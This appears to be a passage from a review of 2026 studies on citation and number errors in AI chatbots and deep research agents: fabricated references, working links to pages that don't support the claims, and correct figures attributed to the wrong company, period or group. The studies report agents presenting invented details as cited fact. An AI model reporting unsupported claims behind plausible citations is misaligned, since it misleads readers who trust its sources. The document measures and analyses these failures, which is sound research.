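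*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduces CiteTracer, a checker that reports which detail of a reference is wrong. It correctly classified 97.55% of 2,450 test references as real, unclear or fabricated. It also caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers. That second set contained no genuine references, so a program that called everything fake would have scored 100%, and the 97.1% figure doesn't measure how often CiteTracer raises false alarms.

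### Conferences and courts

Most of those 957 references came from ICLR 2026, another major machine learning conference. According to Li and colleagues, its organizers rejected 647 submissions without review because they contained fabricated references. The numbers are smaller but rising at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference. *Testing Our Foundations* found three fabricated references in its 2025 proceedings and 17, across seven publications, in its 2026 proceedings. The researchers counted only cases they could confirm by hand.

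Zhao and colleagues searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. They found that the share without a match was stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attribute the increase to language models. Measuring only the increase avoids counting ordinary typing errors and obscure publications as fabrications, but it gives only a total and can't identify individual fabricated references.

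By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of published medical and biological papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued. Most affected papers had only a few nonexistent references among many genuine ones. Peer review didn't reliably remove them. When Zhao and colleagues compared biology manuscripts with their published versions, 85% of the nonexistent references were still there.

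It's hard to tell how much of this came from chatbots with web search, because a reference list doesn't record what software produced it. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may be the reason. The timing fits, but other uses of language models were growing too. If search led many more people to take references from chatbots, it could even increase the total number of fabrications while making each answer more reliable.

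In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), before web search became a standard part of ChatGPT, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited nonexistent cases from the chatbot. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Dahl and others in which the error rate of models without retrieval on questions about US federal cases ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

Web search hasn't solved the problem for legal questions. In the HalluHard test, about a third of claims about legal cases still failed with search, including claims that cited real cases that didn't support them. A legal research tool can avoid citing nonexistent cases by copying every citation from its own database, but the model may still misdescribe what the court decided. Lawyers may find that error harder to notice, since the case exists when they look it up.

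### Copying the record instead of rewriting it

Szeider's system, MCP-DBLP, keeps the model from writing the final text of academic references. It connects a chatbot to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications. A researcher can write something as vague as "Devlin paper from 2018". The model searches the database, chooses a record, and passes on only the record's ID and a short label for the citation. Ordinary software then fetches the record from DBLP and saves it directly to a file, so the model can't alter the authors' names, page numbers or DOI in the saved version.

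Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 deliberately vague references, running each experiment three times. One version had only web search. Another could search DBLP but had to write out the reference itself, and the third copied the record directly.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
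| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Access to the database was enough to eliminate false details, even when the model wrote the reference itself. Copying the record directly fixed the model's frequent omissions. The test also suited the system well, because every paper was in DBLP and the correct answers came from there. The same method would need another database for a book, a news report or a medical paper.

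Rao and Callison-Burch tried a less strict version with clibib, a tool that retrieves records from several databases. When they gave the models a retrieved record and asked them to correct their earlier reference, the share of entirely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the details that had been right became wrong. Separating the steps seems to help, since GPT-5 and Claude introduced errors into 4.8% of the details they had previously got right when they had to search, call the tool and write the reference in one go.

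The gain to 78.3% is probably inflated. The software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own files, which a user with only a title wouldn't have. Rao and Callison-Burch had also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers.

Database lookup is much better at fixing details than at finding the right paper. Lookup with clibib fully corrected 57.9% of the references with one or two errors, but only two of the 14 that mostly described another paper. In Szeider's test, nearly one reference in six was an exact copy of the wrong record. Some requests, such as "Chaki ieee25", matched several papers, and the model had to choose one without clarification. Szeider expects fewer of these errors in normal use, when the chatbot can show the user the candidates.

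## Deep research reports: working links to pages that do not support the claim

Unsupported claims with working links matter most in deep research reports, which can contain more than a hundred links, far more than most readers will open. Two 2026 studies measured the problem. One tested the citations in finished reports, and the other traced bad sentences to the part of the system that wrote them.

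### Three tests of each citation

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, built research agents on 14 models and gave them questions from a pool of 130. Their instructions set a minimum amount of searching. Software then split the finished reports into sentences, matched the sentences to links and downloaded the linked pages. Each citation went through three tests:

1. Does the link work? Missing pages, paywalls and blocked requests all count as failures.
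2. Is the page on the topic of the sentence? A judge model decides this from up to 5,000 characters of the page.
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence, such as its numbers and dates? A judge model decides this too.

The table gives the share of citations that passed each test, for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
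|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
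| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all of these links led to a working page, usually about the right subject. But with the median model, the page supported the claims it was cited for only 54% of the time. A quick look at a few links would therefore make these reports seem much more reliable than they are.

The three remaining models, whose weights are public, often failed at an earlier stage, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

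Newer models didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on facts, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its predecessor. Some of this may be chance, because each model seems to have answered only about 30 of the 130 questions. For every model, the share of questions that led to a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth.

### What happens when the agent searches more

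For two of the models, Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (requests to search the web or open a page). The table shows the share of citations that passed the test on facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
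| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, an average of 42. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. A model that has read more pages has more chances to attribute a claim to the wrong page.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors found in logs of agents' work, and two of the types may also explain why cited pages don't support a report's claims. The first, called synthesis hallucination, occurs when a report's structure requires something the search hasn't found and the model fills the gap from memory. In the second, the agent drifts away from the original question as the collected text grows. Longer research could make both more common.

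The numbers are shakier than the headline suggests, and they don't show that each extra search does further damage. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and 20 between 100 and 150, but only 9 between 10 and 100. Claude's score barely changed after 50 calls.

Onweller and colleagues also don't say how many citations each percentage is based on. The percentages are consistent with very small counts, such as 11 out of 14 for 78.6% and 4 out of 5 for 80.0%, but also with multiples of those. If the counts are that small, Claude's decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large for that, but so few citations may all come from one report, and an unusual report could then shift the score a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the main comparison, lower than at any search depth here, so the choice of questions evidently changes scores by at least a few points.

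The scoring rules could also cause part of the decline. The software applies a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own. Suppose a model writes three sentences of analysis and then a sales figure, with a link to a page that gives the figure. Most readers would see one good citation and three sentences without a source, but the software counts four citations, three of which fail. If an agent that searches more also writes longer passages between links, its score will fall even though its links are as good as before. The topic test wouldn't detect this, because the analysis and the page are about the same subject.

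The judge model fails a citation if the page contradicts the sentence, if the page leaves the fact out, or if the model is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues don't break the failures down by reason, so we can't tell how many of the unsupported claims were wrong. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, claims that no cited page mentioned were more than twice as common as contradicted ones.

Finally, the judge may not have seen the whole page. The topic test had a limit of 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, and the paper doesn't say whether the test on facts had a limit too. If it did, the judge would have counted a figure on page 30 of a PDF as missing. If longer research leads agents to more long documents, these errors could also look like an effect of search depth.

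Truncated pages can cause real errors as well as scoring errors, and may have done so when Bing summarized Gap's results. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model with about four billion parameters. Giving the model more of each retrieved page raised the share of its cited claims that the source supported from 45% to 58%. When the model started from the correct sources instead, giving it more of each page raised the share from 37% to 58%. The amount of text the model received from each page evidently mattered more than whether it had the right page.

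Some decline with longer research is believable, since both models showed it and there are good reasons to expect it. But the fall from 79% to 17% is an unreliable estimate of its size.

### Why other tests give different scores

Cited pages supported the claims much more often in an earlier test. For *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Du, Xu and colleagues wrote 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese, and ran them on products available in April and May 2025. A judge model listed each statement with its cited web address and merged duplicates. It then read each cited page and checked whether the page supported the statement.

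| System | Citations that support their statement | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 |

These results do not show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark, but they tested their own agents, not the companies' finished products. The scoring rules also differed. Du and colleagues counted only statements that the judge model had matched to a web address, so a sentence of unsourced analysis would probably have been left out of the calculation instead of counted as a failure.

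Their results also don't fit another conclusion of Onweller and colleagues, that models can cite more only by citing less accurately. Google's system supplied 14 times as many supported statements per report as Grok, with nearly the same accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary model with a search tool, supplied 32 per report with 93.7% accuracy, while the four OpenAI models with search supplied four or five with 85% to 88% accuracy.

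*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on requests from Perplexity users, each with an expert-written checklist of about 39 items. About five items on each checklist concern citations, mainly whether the report cites primary sources such as company filings and official documents. Scores on the citation items ranged from 42% to 65%. A report that cited a newspaper for a company's revenue could lose points even if the newspaper had the right figure. A report could also earn points for citing the right filing without anyone checking whether the filing supported the claim.

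Perplexity's own system came first, which invites suspicion, but Du and colleagues, who had no connection with Perplexity, ranked Perplexity, Google and OpenAI in the same order on citations. The scores themselves are less reliable than the ranking. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70% overall with one judge model and 43% with another.

At the other extreme, *DREAM* (2026) gives citation scores of about 5 and 1 out of 100 to two research agents whose code is public. Most of their claims had no citation, which the measure penalizes heavily. One of the two still had the highest factuality score of the three agents compared, 58 out of 100.

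| Test | What the score measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations whose page supports the facts, with a link also covering earlier sentences | 39–77% (leading companies' models) |
| Du and colleagues | Statements with an address whose page supports them | 78–90% (deep research products) |
| *DRACO* | Items on an expert checklist, mainly about citing primary sources | 42–65% |
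| *DREAM* | Citation integrity, including whether claims have a source at all | About 1 and 5 out of 100 (two agents) |

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark for professional research, warns that comparisons between benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. All three differ here, so none of these scores can be treated as a general error rate for deep research.

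### Tracing a bad sentence to its origin

None of these tests shows how a bad citation gets into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated this using three systems with public code, so that they could record everything the parts of each system passed to one another. These were the three highest-ranked open systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit.

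All three divide the work among several agents, each a language model or service with its own task. Searchers find pages and turn them into excerpts or summaries. Researchers use these to write notes with citations. An orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report, usually without reading the original pages. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from one player to the next.

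The method starts with a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it, then checks whether the last agent to handle the sentence made a mistake. GPT-5 mini is the judge model.

1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence, and software confirms that the passages really appear there. If together they don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
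2. The judge sets aside the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is uncited output.
4. The judge then keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these aren't enough to support it, the sentence has insufficient citations.
5. If the sentence passes all these checks, the agent did its job correctly, given what it had received. The method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and starts again. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

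| Error | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator added details about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety that weren't in its input |
| Uncited input | An explanation of how to interpret investment models came from a researcher's note that gave no source for it |
| Uncited output | A researcher correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator repeated the point without the link |
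| Insufficient citations | A researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but the cited press release didn't contain the percentage |

A hallucination in this sense can be true. Some of the details about Japanese consumers appear on the page that the orchestrator cited, even though no other agent had passed them on. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about the subject.

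The judge model reads the text that the system recorded while it was working, so, unlike in the PwC study, a paywall or a later change to the page can't affect the result.

### Where the errors arise

Hirsch and colleagues first tested each agent separately. They took up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 tasks, which gave 110 to 200 samples for each agent in this table. The percentages are failure rates.

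| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's excerpts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher's summaries of a single page | None | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher's summaries across several pages | 62.0% | None | None |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapter drafts | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

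In AI-Q, excerpts failed 3.8% of the time and summaries 62.0%, but only part of that gap can come from the number of pages. Software copies the excerpts word for word, so they can go wrong only by losing context. The summaries are short answers that Tavily, a commercial search service, returns with its results, and neither MS-Agent nor TrajectoryKit uses them. A better comparison is with the single-page summaries that language models wrote in those two systems, which failed only 0.9% and 14.9% of the time. Summarizing one page seems fairly safe, while combining several seems to cause more errors.

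The quality of the model matters too. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator but a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as its researcher. Hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's errors and 31% of the orchestrator's. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, and most of its errors at every stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues point out that they didn't test the same system with different models, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of its role.

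They then traced errors back from the final reports. In AI-Q, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them (citation recall). The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors, the researchers 14.8% and the searcher 0.4%. This seems to conflict with the table, where the orchestrator is far more reliable than the agents that feed it.

The difference arises because much of what the researchers write never reaches the report, and because the method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the link, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore shows where the last mistake occurred, and a perfect orchestrator would not have removed that share of the errors.

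About 70% of the orchestrator's mistakes were also about citations, either missing or incomplete citations or reliance on unsourced notes. The other 30% were hallucinations. Sentences with no citation at all made up 48% of the mistakes. Readers can easily see that a citation is missing, so these sentences are less misleading than ones that link to the wrong page.

MS-Agent had a similar but more extreme problem. Its citation recall was only 28.5%, partly because its reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. The orchestrator and the reporter, an agent that drafts the chapters, each accounted for about half of the errors.

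TrajectoryKit was much worse, with a citation recall of 7.1%. Of the errors in its reports, 95% were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic linked to a page that didn't contain it. Yet its reports scored competitively with MS-Agent's for overall quality. A finding in *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) may explain why. Judge models that gave a report a single overall rating agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once a model had judged a report favourably, it rarely examined the details.

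### One sentence through the chain

An error can persist through every handover, as it did in a sentence AI-Q wrote about the United States Space Force. The topic was cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon.

The search service summarized several pages about a new Space Force office for cislunar programs. The summary said the office would get data on objects in space to NASA, other defense agencies, allies and civilian users. It also said an engine test for the Oracle-M satellite had confirmed that the data would go into joint databases. None of the pages contained these commitments.

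The researcher received the summary and the pages' addresses, then wrote that the office would put tracking data into joint databases and distribute it to military and civilian users. It cited two of the pages, one about the office and one about the engine test. The researcher made no mistake given what it had received.

The orchestrator then wrote that "public reporting" showed the Space Force had set up a cislunar coordination function, with plans to add tracking data to shared databases. It cited three real articles. This claim, too, was a fair summary of the researcher's notes.

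The links lead to real articles about the right office and the right satellite. Most of the sentence is correct, but the articles don't mention the plan to share the data. The orchestrator would have had to check the pages to discover this, because its notes matched the sentence.

But the searcher caused few errors. Hirsch and colleagues attribute 200 of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, which implies a total of about 236. The searcher's 0.4% share is therefore a single error, probably this one.

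Errors that began with a researcher were more common, at 35. In one case, a researcher invented a feature for scheduling changes in computing capacity in Google's cloud software, including commands to type in, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator left out the commands and mentioned scheduled limits only in general terms, with links to the same documentation. This left readers much less to check, since the commands would have been easy to disprove.

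In another case, the researcher wrote that infrastructure made up 6–7% of the assets of large investors linked to public pensions, and cited only an OECD report that didn't support this. The figures came from other documents available to the researcher. The orchestrator copied the figures and the link. Someone who opened the OECD report might conclude that the system had invented the numbers, when it had actually attributed them to the wrong document.

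### Two attempts to reduce the errors

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to make two changes to AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 English tasks. In one version, software removed the researchers' notes and gave the orchestrator the original excerpts from the pages the notes cited. The other version added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

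| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 points without lowering the quality score. But the standard errors on recall are between 3 and 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance. All three versions worked on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only averages. The results for the excerpts are a little more convincing because precision also rose by 6.5 points.

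With the added instruction, sentences with no citation fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, but all citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%. The other citation errors, incomplete citations and reliance on unsourced notes, must therefore have grown from about 22% of its errors to 47%. The orchestrator seems to have sometimes responded to the instruction by attaching a link that supported only part of the sentence, which may be worse for a reader than no link. Precision still rose slightly, so most of the links were good.

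The figures for the original version help explain why Onweller and colleagues found so many more failures than Du and colleagues. In the same reports, 88% of citations supported their sentence, but only 65% of the sentences that needed support had it. Du and colleagues measured something close to the first figure, and the products they tested scored between 78% and 90%. Onweller and colleagues also applied links to earlier sentences, which brought their measure closer to the second figure. GPT-5.2, the model behind AI-Q's orchestrator, scored 59% on their measure. The systems and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison, but a large part of the gap probably comes from sentences that had no link of their own.

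The tracing results cover only 20 English tasks and leave out tables, where many of a report's figures are likely to be. Hirsch and colleagues also had people classify 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the automatic method matched their labels for 76%. That agreement is high enough to show that citation errors outnumber hallucinations in the orchestrator's work, but too low to treat a figure like 84.7% as precise. The method picked the same supporting passages as people in 75% of cases. Because each extra step can go wrong, errors traced through several agents are less certain than those found at the orchestrator.

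### Newer models

Tests of whether cited pages support the claims have used models that are no longer the newest. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2, and the newest models in the PwC study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test of seven research agents, including some newer ones. Each agent searched five times for up to 20 articles, all published before 2005, on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Five of the agents, including those based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references. This agrees with other signs that fabricated references are becoming rarer, although the test covered only one narrow topic.

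The check covered whether each paper existed and whether its details were correct, so the result doesn't show how often the papers supported the agents' claims about them. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers experts had selected. Of the real papers the agents cited, 37% were not freely accessible. For those, an agent may have had access only to the abstract, and a reader without a subscription would have the same difficulty checking the claim.

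## Financial figures: correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers

Many financial questions require a figure that no page contains, such as a ratio, a growth rate or the total for a group of companies. The chatbot has to find the inputs and calculate the result. It can now use a program for the calculation, so most of the remaining mistakes are in the inputs. The chatbot calculates correctly but uses a number from the wrong year, company or line of the accounts. These are binding errors, as when Bing presented Gap's reported margin as its adjusted margin.

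### One ratio in four stages

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinDeepIndicator*, tested how well models with live web search produce such figures from start to finish. Their benchmark, published in August, has 3,350 questions about 234 financial indicators, drawing on ten years of data and 800 listed companies in the United States and China. One question asks for IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets from 2019 to 2021. Yang and colleagues score the answer in four stages:

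1. **Formula.** The ratio is total liabilities divided by total assets, times 100%.
2. **Data.** The system has to find both totals for each of the three years, which makes six figures.
3. **Calculation.** It divides each year's liabilities by the same year's assets.
4. **Answer.** It picks the lowest of the three ratios.

With $L_t$ for liabilities and $A_t$ for assets in year $t$, the whole task is

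$$\min_{t \,\in\, \{2019,\,2020,\,2021\}} \; \frac{L_t}{A_t} \times 100\%$$

Some invented round numbers show how an error can travel through these stages.

| Year | Liabilities | Assets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 2020 | 66 | 120 | 55% |
| 2021 | 63 | 90 | 70% |

The correct answer is 55%. If the system divides the 2020 liabilities by the 2019 assets, it gets 66% for 2020 and reports 60% as the lowest ratio, even though every division and the comparison are correct. If it instead makes the same mistake with 2021, it gets 63% rather than 70% for that year but still reports 55% as the lowest, so checking only the final answer would not reveal the wrong input.

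An answer that depends on several figures is also more likely to be wrong. If errors were independent, a system that finds the right figure 90% of the time would get all six right only 53% of the time. The errors aren't independent, because all six figures come from a few balance sheets, but the example shows why a system that is good at looking up single figures can be poor at ratios.

Yang and colleagues gave seven models a single web search per question. They also turned the best three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-Max, into agents that could search repeatedly and run Python code. Most systems got more than 70% of the formulas right, but the best system got about 40% of the final answers right. The Claude agent answered about 52% of the easy questions correctly and under 30% of the hard ones. Macroeconomic indicators such as trade and labor figures were the worst category,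 and most models scored below 30% on them. Statistical agencies publish these figures in several versions, which differ in frequency, region and seasonal adjustment.

### Where the failures began

Yang and colleagues took 100 failed answers from each of the three agents and identified the first error in each answer.

| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong figure retrieved | 50.1% |
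| Needed figure missing | 19.8% |
| Wrong time period | 10.2% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| Wrong or incomplete formula | 8.6% |
| Arithmetic | 2.7% |
| Wrong quantity given as the answer | 1.0% |

The first four rows are all problems with data and add up to 87.7%. Typical mistakes were taking a number from the wrong row of a table and mixing reporting periods.

The figure for arithmetic errors is low partly because the method counts only the first error. An agent that retrieved the wrong number and then miscalculated appears in the table only under data. The benchmark also compares each figure with its own reference data, so an agent could have failed for using a restated figure or a different but legitimate version of a statistic.

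In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by giving the agents the formula and the data, so they only had to do the calculation and give the answer. Accuracy on company and macroeconomic indicators then generally exceeded 80% and often came close to 100%. For these indicators, at least, the main difficulty was finding the right data.

Technical indicators, which investors calculate from past prices and trading volumes, were hard for agents even when the data was supplied. Agents handled the easy ones fairly well, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the medium and hard ones. These calculations run over moving windows of days and require many steps in the right order. The 2.7% therefore probably understates how often the calculation itself is a problem for technical indicators.

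The 40% is also a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. The strongest models did considerably better on two newer benchmarks with different questions.

### When calculation scores are lower than data scores

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. It tested 15 models, again with web search and Python, on 123 tasks written by finance professionals. Every model scored lower on calculating and presenting the answer than on gathering the data. The gap was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

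The scoring explains at least part of this. One task asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. Meta's four quarterly figures add up to $85.278 billion and an industry report gives $117.70 billion for the market, so the answer is 72.45%. A system can earn 20 points for using the right sources, 50 for the right data and 30 for the sum, the percentage and the final answer.

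If a chatbot gets the figure for one of Meta's four quarters wrong, it loses 30 of the 50 points for data. It also loses all 30 points for calculation, even if its arithmetic is correct, because the sum and the percentage no longer match the reference. FinFIRST's results are therefore compatible with the finding that most failures begin with the data.

The Meta task also shows how easy it is to misread a correct ratio. The answer to the question is 72.45%, but a chatbot would be wrong to call that Meta's share of the US market, because Meta's revenue includes Canada and the market total doesn't.

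Claude Opus 5 earned 87.6% of the points but met every requirement on only 69% of the tasks, compared with 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the tasks where answer and evidence could be scored separately, the 15 models gave 1,150 correct answers, and 201 of these (17.5%) lacked some of the required evidence. The share was 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### A correct number with the wrong owner

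Neither benchmark records how often a wrong answer contains a number copied correctly from a real document. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured this in October with three recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models had no web access and searched a fixed set of 2,163 documents, nearly all filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The results can't show how often chatbots make these errors on the live web, but a fixed set allows software to trace each number to the exact place it came from.

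One of the 540 questions was how many shares of the video game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The number comes from a real Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings. But those 256 shares belonged to only one of the three firms through which the group reported. The group held 2,854,645 shares in total.

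Zhu and colleagues put each number in an answer through three checks:

- **Value.** Do the digits match the source? For a calculated figure, do the inputs match, and is the arithmetic right? The filing does say 256, so the answer passes.
- **Binding.** Does the number refer to what the answer says it does? The 256 shares belong to one firm and the answer attributes them to the group, so it fails.
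- **Support.** Does an authoritative source back both the number and its binding? The cited row says nothing about the group's holding, so the answer fails again.

Comparing the answer with the true total would expose the error, but someone who already had the true total wouldn't need to ask.

Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. They calculate how common it is as

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,(1 - B_i)$$

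where $N$ is the number of claims that the software could score. $V_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and $B_i$ does the same for binding. The product is 1 only when the value is right and the binding is wrong. For the Point72 answer, it is $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$.

The questions cover three kinds of filings: ordinary financial statements, tables of deferred pay (money executives have earned but will receive later), and Form 13F reports on shareholdings.

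| Filing | Model | Value correct | Binding correct | Right value, wrong binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91.6% | 92.5% | 5.4% |
| Deferred pay | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.4% | 93.7% | 6.2% |
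| Shareholdings | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.9% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 97.7% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.9% | 65.4% | 34.3% |

A few claims have the right binding but a wrong value, so the last column isn't simply the difference between the two before it. For DeepSeek on shareholdings, 92.9% of claims had the right value, including 34.3% that had the wrong binding, so 58.6% passed both checks.

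Claude and GPT made very few errors of this kind on financial statements and deferred pay. Bing's mistakes with Gap's quarterly results would be unusual for them, at least when they have the right documents. They made many more errors on shareholdings, mainly because of questions like the one about Point72. When a question asked for a group's combined holding, the models passed the value check on about 91% of claims but the binding check on only 42% to 49%. They passed the binding check on 88% to 100% of claims when the question asked for one manager's position, using the same form.

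To answer a question about a group's total holding, a model has to work out which affiliated firms count and add up rows from several filings. The models often gave one firm's holding as the total. Claude, for instance, reported 23,240,649 Broadcom shares for the Prudential group, a plausible figure that was the holding of only one member, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203.

The other parts of a binding went wrong too, as these examples show.

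| Part of the binding | What the model reported | What was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year, $4,892 million, as its current debt (Claude) | $4,955 million |
| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt from a first-quarter report, $7,832 million, as the year-end figure (DeepSeek) | $9,227 million |
| Unit | $0.54 million in deferred pay at JPMorgan Chase (Claude) | $542 |

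### How reliable the binding scores are

The group results come from 60 questions about nine groups, so one or two unusual groups could shift the percentages a lot. In 24 of those questions, no other member's shares counted, so the manager's own holding was the right answer.

The scoring software was also a large source of error at first. When Zhu and colleagues reviewed Claude's answers that the software had marked as failures, they found 18 kinds of scoring mistakes, such as misread dates and refusals counted as missing answers. Fixing them raised the share of Claude's claims with a correct binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed. Because the fixes were based on Claude's answers, the software may still misread some of the other two models' answers.

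A financial analyst then checked 360 claims against the filings. When the results are weighted to represent all the scored claims, the analyst judged the binding correct in 88.0% of cases, close to the software's 90.6%. The software was too lenient on group questions. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 group claims in the sample that the software had passed, and accepted only one of the 59 it had failed. The true rate for group questions may therefore be lower than 42% to 49%.

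Two other features of the test make the models hard to compare. The software couldn't score 37% of Claude's claims, against 4% of GPT's and 21% of DeepSeek's. Claude and GPT also declined to give about 18% of the requested figures, while DeepSeek declined only 3%. A model that declines the difficult questions will make fewer errors on those it answers. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues don't rank the three models.

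Some of the errors also occurred because the models' searches missed necessary text. Each model could run up to six searches, each returning five excerpts. In a separate trial with standard queries, that many searches found all the necessary text for only 57% of the questions. A model that retrieves only one firm's filing can't calculate the group total, but its answer could state that the total is missing.

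### Fiscal years, adjusted prices and needless calculations

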